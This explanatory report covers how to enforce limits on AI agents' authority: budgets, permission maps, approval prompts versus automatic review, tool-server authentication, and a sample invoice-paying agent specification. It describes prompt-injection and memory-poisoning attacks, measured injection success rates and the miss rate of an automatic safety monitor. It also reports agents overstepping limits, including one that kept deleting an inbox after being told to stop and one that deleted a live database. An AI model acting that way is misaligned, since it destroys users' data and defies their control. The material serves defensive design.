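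A booking site sometimes stops responding before it is clear whether it took the payment. The harness then keeps the money reserved until the payment is confirmed or ruled out. Any repeat request uses the same reference number, so the site can match it to the original purchase and charge only once. A site that doesn't check these numbers could still charge twice.

An attacker could also get around the limit by splitting the trip into five tasks, each with a new €100 budget. To prevent this, Wei and Xiong add a limit on the total a user's agents can spend across tasks.

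The problem also arises with data. An agent allowed to look up one customer at a time can copy the whole customer list if nobody limits the number of lookups. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on such totals as one of the two main gaps in current authorisation systems.

### Permissions spread across several agents

A shared budget limits one known total, but when many agents work in one organisation, it may not be obvious which of their permissions are dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to search for such combinations before the agents run.

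The method maps which agents can influence which others. Agent U can influence agent V if U can write to something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as influence in both directions, because even an agent that only hands out tasks reads the replies, which may contain injected text.

The map includes a link only if it connects sufficiently distant parts of the organisation. The distance between two resources is

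d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0. F rises from 1 to 2 as the resources become more sensitive. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which has a depth of 1. For sensitive resources with F = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The organisation sets its threshold at exactly this value, so the map includes links between the two departments.

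An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it may do itself, together with everything that the agents it can reach on the map may do. Like Miller's cruder estimate of authority, this assumes that every agent along the way will cooperate. The method limits how far apart the actions in one agent's effective autonomy may be, and it requires someone to approve every link. It also flags three kinds of combination:

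- An agent that can approve access to something influences the agent that would use the access.
- An agent that needs an approval influences the agent that decides.
- A chain of influence connects areas that the organisation wants to keep separate.

In one case, a requesting agent writes evidence into a queue. A deciding agent reads the queue and can release a restricted file to the requester. Each agent stays within the limit on its own reach, but the method flags the pair because the requester could manipulate the decision.

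Ordinary approval also works this way, since applicants usually supply the evidence. A flag is therefore a reason to examine the arrangement, but doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. Parisel presents the method as a screening tool and illustrates it with an invented organisation, so its false alarm rate in a real one is unknown.

The method can also miss real dangers. It measures the distance between resources and ignores what an agent does to them, so the map doesn't distinguish reading a file from deleting it. The threshold also removes some genuine links. In the example, the deciding agent also writes to a queue that the requester reads, but the map omits this link because the distance is only about 0.014. Two agents in the same accounts department, one that adds suppliers and one that pays them, could have an equally short link and together pay a fraudulent supplier. A firm would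 need a lower threshold to find that pair, and would then have many more links to review.

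## What bounded authority requires in practice

If a firm's policy allows its agent to pay invoices up to €1,000, software must enforce that limit by identifying the agent, looking up its limit and refusing larger payments. Without these checks, the agent could still empty the account. People also have to maintain the software and respond when something goes wrong.

### Six requirements

For a stated limit to be a real one, a firm needs six things:

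- An identified agent and an identified grantor. If the agent shares a login with two bookkeepers, the payment system can't hold it to a lower limit than theirs, and nobody can tell afterwards who made a payment. The firm also has to know who granted a permission, because that person may not have been entitled to.
- A grant with a scope and an expiry date. The scope gives the check something to compare each action with. The expiry date ends permissions that nobody remembers to remove.
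- A check that the agent can't skip. If the agent can reach the bank by a second route, a limit on the first route protects nothing.
- Revocation. Someone must be able to end the grant early, along with any permissions the agent has passed on and any payments waiting in a queue.
- A record of actions that the agent can't edit. Without one, the firm can't establish what the agent did or which payments to reverse.
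- Someone answerable. If no named person has to read the record and put mistakes right, probably nobody will.

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker explains how to make a check on tool calls unavoidable for agents that run in the cloud. He works at Amazon Web Services, which sells the product he describes. The agent runs in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway, so even a misled model cannot bypass it. The gateway holds the tools and compares every call with a written policy.

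The policy still has to match what the firm means. Brooker gives an example of a rule, stated in words, that allows only one refund per order and caps it at the purchase price. His sample policy code is simpler and lets a refund agent return any amount under 500. With that code alone, the agent could refund 499 on an order worth 20, then do it again. To enforce the rule as stated in words, the gateway would also need the order's price and a record of earlier refunds.

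Revocation has to work outside the model too. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* describes an agent managing a security researcher's inbox that began deleting messages and continued after being told to stop. A stop message is more text for the model to read, whereas withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox works whatever the model does. But as Wei and Xiong point out, withdrawing access doesn't retrieve information that has already left.

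Responsibility is easy to overlook because an agent can appear to take it. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that a colleague who signs off a change can face questions and sanctions. An agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the firm has assigned someone that responsibility. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, quotes Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, who proposes that the manager who approved the agent's use answer for its results, and that the head of security answer for its limits and for how quickly staff can stop it.

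### Authority and autonomy

An agent's authority is separate from its autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it act without its user's involvement. The essay describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. The table's last column applies these levels to an agent that handles invoices.

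| Level | User's role | What the bookkeeper does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She does the work and asks the agent for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent divide the invoices, and she can take over any of the agent's |
| 3 | Consultant | She comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions |
| 4 | Approver | She hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for something important |
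| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and switch the agent off |

Either quantity can be high while the other is low. The essay gives the example of an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. Conversely, a firm could let an agent propose payments of any size to anyone but require a person to confirm each one.

The second arrangement is safe only if the person refuses the bad payments. The essay makes a similar point about safety tests of whether an agent can earn money by itself. A level 4 agent might fail such a test only because it needs a simple approval. If users readily give that approval, the agent is nearly as risky as a level 5 agent that passes.

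The essay also proposes certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent works with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool would require a new assessment. A firm could learn from the certificate how much an agent involves its user, but would still need to know how much the agent can spend and whom it can pay.

### How products let people set limits

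Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, used public documentation to compare 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let people set boundaries, such as which folders or websites the agent can reach. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 accept written rules. None let users label sources as trusted or untrusted, although eight of the research papers that Wang, Li and Tian reviewed proposed such labels for data, tools or agents.

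The table shows some of the settings for coding agents and for more general assistants. Claude Code's default has changed since.

| Product | Starting limits | When it asks | How access widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (coding) | Blocked commands; a sandbox the user can switch on | Shell commands and file edits | "Always allow" |
| Codex (coding) | Writes in the project folder; no network | Before an action leaves the sandbox | The user chooses a mode with full access |
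| Cursor (coding) | Edits files without asking | Shell commands | Auto-Run, which skips approval |
| Copilot CLI (coding) | Only folders the user trusts | Commands | Permissions for the whole session, or a mode that skips approval |
| Devin (coding) | An isolated machine and chosen projects | For its plan, then for the finished change | The user grants more access |
| Manus (general) | An isolated machine in the cloud | Terminal commands | "Always Allow" |
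| ChatGPT Actions (general) | Actions that somebody has set up | Calls to outside services | Somebody adds an action |
| OpenClaw (personal) | A list of tools for each agent | High-risk actions | The user edits the list |

Some of these limits are much firmer than others. Codex relies on a sandbox that the operating system enforces, while a rule in Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file, or in Cursor's equivalent, is text that the model reads. Wang and colleagues compare such a rule to asking the agent to promise to behave. Ordinary users mostly have the weaker kind, because firmer rules usually require configuration files, code or an administrator's account.

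The products also differ in what they show the person who has to approve the agent's work. ChatGPT Actions may ask only whether to allow an action. Claude Code shows the command, which mainly helps programmers, and Devin shows the changed code.

An agent's access tends to grow during use, since each click on "always allow" adds a permission. Wang and colleagues name only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, that support narrowing it again, though they also mention that users can edit Claude Code's settings. Excess access can cause damage. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that allowed changes to live systems during development work.

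### Approving without reading

No product that Wang and colleagues examined relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, and they treat the popularity of human approval as evidence that security requires it. That evidence soon weakened, because in August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans. In this "auto mode", a second model decides whether each risky action is something the user wanted.

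Anthropic's reason for auto mode was that people had largely stopped reading the approval prompts. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and deserve approval.

To test people's attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

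Auto mode let through only six of the commands that testers refused. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding the human check to auto mode would have stopped almost no additional commands.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose database is at risk might check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less. But the gap is so large that these reservations probably don't reverse the result for obvious dangers.

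The automatic check is less reliable on subtle dangers. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

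Outside testers at Trajectory Labs measured how automatic checks affect prompt injection, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic review. For Claude models, the rate was 0.09% without auto mode and zero with it, so the check made little measurable difference. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks written for the newer ones might succeed more often.

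Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

A sandbox also reduces interruptions, because actions contained within it don't need anyone's approval. According to Anthropic figures cited by Wang and colleagues, sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. It can't help with actions that must take effect outside the sandbox, such as paying a supplier.

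### Interruptions and standing permissions

An interruption has a cost, c, in time and attention. Suppose an action would be harmful with probability p and would then do damage H, and that a person refuses a harmful action with probability q. Asking is worthwhile when

p · q · H > c

If q falls from 17% to 5%, as the experiment suggests it can, a prompt late in the session prevents less than a third as much harm as an early one but interrupts the user just as much. Each prompt about a trivial action therefore makes later prompts about important actions less useful.

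A standing permission avoids the interruption but leaves the full expected harm, p · H, every time the action comes up, until somebody withdraws the permission. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

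Without an automatic check, many users would realistically have had hardly any check at all. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

People may pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections were probably about the plans' quality, but they suggest that users had read them. Wang and colleagues also describe a research system, RTBAS, that requests approval only for actions it rates as risky. In tests it prevented every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, but no product they examined had adopted it.

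A sensible division is to run routine actions in a sandbox, give the agent narrow standing permissions for small, reversible actions, and have it ask a person only before rare actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

### How far practice falls short

Many tools don't identify the caller. The Model Context Protocol at first required no authentication. A March 2025 revision made OAuth the required method for authentication over the web. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

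*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the original study behind the survey of tool servers that Wei and Xiong cite. The researchers collected 28,715 candidate addresses from search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and received valid responses from 7,973 live servers.

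| How the server identifies callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row somewhat overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, telephone numbers and addresses.

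Zhou and colleagues also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested. This result may not apply to all OAuth servers, because the researchers could test only those that let a new program register itself and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, which were probably better protected.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) counted 687 tools across 640 servers that let anyone who could reach the server run commands on it without authentication. Of the 414 servers it audited more closely, 380 had no OAuth. Some of those 380 did require a token, but the tokens were often predictable or empty.

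Organisations also report gaps in other requirements. In the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz describes, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems reach data and other systems, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes. Asked for their two main controls, only a quarter named an explicit definition of what the agent may do, the least common answer.

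These are managers' descriptions of their own organisations, so the true share with a complete record may be lower. Nandakumara's explanation is that firms put off defining the limits until they understand the agent better, and "that day rarely comes".

Official standards are at an early stage. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST, opened a consultation in February 2026. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks, among other things, whether an agent's identity should last only as long as a task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports over 600 formal responses. In November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), was still inviting comments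 on whether to build a demonstration, and a draft project description was still to come.

NIST staff have published advice in a series of posts, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and, in October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Fisher argues that identity systems have had many of these difficulties for decades, and that existing standards are the right foundation. Firms therefore have little reason to wait for a new standard before they give an agent its own login, set an expiry date or keep a log.

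### A specification for an agent that pays invoices

A small office could write down the limits on such an agent as follows. The amounts and periods are illustrative.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Agent | It has its own login, which no person or other program uses. |
| Grantor | The finance director signs the grant. |
| Answerable people | The finance director answers for the payments. The IT manager answers for the harness and for stopping the agent. |
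| Expiry | The grant ends after 90 days, or as soon as the agent's model or tools change. |
| Tools | The agent may read the invoice mailbox, the orders and the payee register, propose a payment, and send the bookkeeper a question. It has no outgoing email, web access or command line. |
| Payment details | The agent supplies an invoice number, a payee number and an amount. The harness takes the bank account from the register. |
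| Conditions | The harness pays each invoice once, and only against an open order with enough money left on it. |
| Amounts without approval | Up to €1,000 for an invoice, €2,000 a week for a supplier and €5,000 a day in total. |
| Larger amounts | The bookkeeper must approve them. Above €10,000, the finance director must approve too. |
| Delay | The bank holds every payment for one working day. |
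| Instructions | Only the bookkeeper may instruct the agent, through her login. Invoices and emails count as information. |
| New payees and changed accounts | The bookkeeper enters them after phoning the supplier on a number she found independently. The finance director confirms. The agent can't edit the register. |
| Memory | The agent may keep notes on an invoice until 30 days after payment, and the bookkeeper's corrections until the grant ends. Each note records its source. Notes may not contain bank accounts, approvals or lists of payees. |
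| Learning | The model's weights stay fixed, and no feedback changes the limits. |
| Record | The harness logs every proposed, refused and completed payment, with the grant and any approver. The agent can't edit the log. |
| Revocation | Any of the three people can stop the agent. The harness then refuses its calls, and the bank cancels payments on hold. |
| Failure | If the harness can't reach the register, the orders or the log, it pays nothing. |

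The bookkeeper is close to an observer for small invoices and an approver for large ones. If the office receives 200 invoices a month and 30 exceed a limit, she gets one or two approval requests a day, few enough to read each one.

The office can also calculate the worst that a completely misled agent could do without approval. It could pay out at most €5,000 a day, and only to registered payees with open orders. If staff notice on the third day, they can cancel that day's payments, so the office loses at most €10,000. This assumes that the harness keeps one running total for all copies of the agent running at once.

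### Three events

An intruder takes over a supplier's real email account and sends the agent a €700 invoice with new bank details. Even if the model treats the message as genuine, the agent can't redirect the payment, because its payment tool has no field for an account number and it can't change the register. If the invoice matches an open order, the harness pays the €700 to the supplier's old account.

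The agent can still pass the request to the bookkeeper, and the fraud could then succeed. No software enforces the rule that she must phone a number she found independently. If she phones the number in the email instead, the intruder will answer, and the finance director may confirm the change because the bookkeeper says she checked. If the change of account was genuine, the limit delays the supplier's payment.

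In the second event, an approved supplier sends an invoice for €4,800. The harness shows the bookkeeper the supplier, the amount and the order, and asks her to approve the payment. If no order covers the amount, the harness refuses to pay even if she approves. But if the order is real and the goods never arrived, she may approve a payment the office doesn't owe, because the specification includes no check that goods were delivered.

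The supplier could also avoid her by splitting the sum into five invoices for €960. Each is below €1,000, and together they are below the daily total. The weekly limit for one supplier stops the third, but the first two go through, at a cost of €1,920. The office could prevent this by requiring confirmation of delivery, but that would add a step for every invoice.

In the third event, the agent's memory contains a note that Brightline Cleaning is an approved payee, with an account number. The note has no recorded source and may be older than the rules about memory. An invoice from Brightline for €300 arrives. Even if the agent trusts the note, the harness pays nothing, because it looks up payees only in the register and Brightline isn't there.

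The agent can ask the bookkeeper to add the company, but if it writes "our approved cleaner", the bookkeeper may think somebody has already checked the company. The harness should therefore add a line saying that the company is not in the payee register.

The register can have the same weakness as the note. If a former employee added Brightline two years ago without any check, the harness will still find a payee number and pay the €300 if there is an open order. The office should therefore verify its existing payees before the grant begins.
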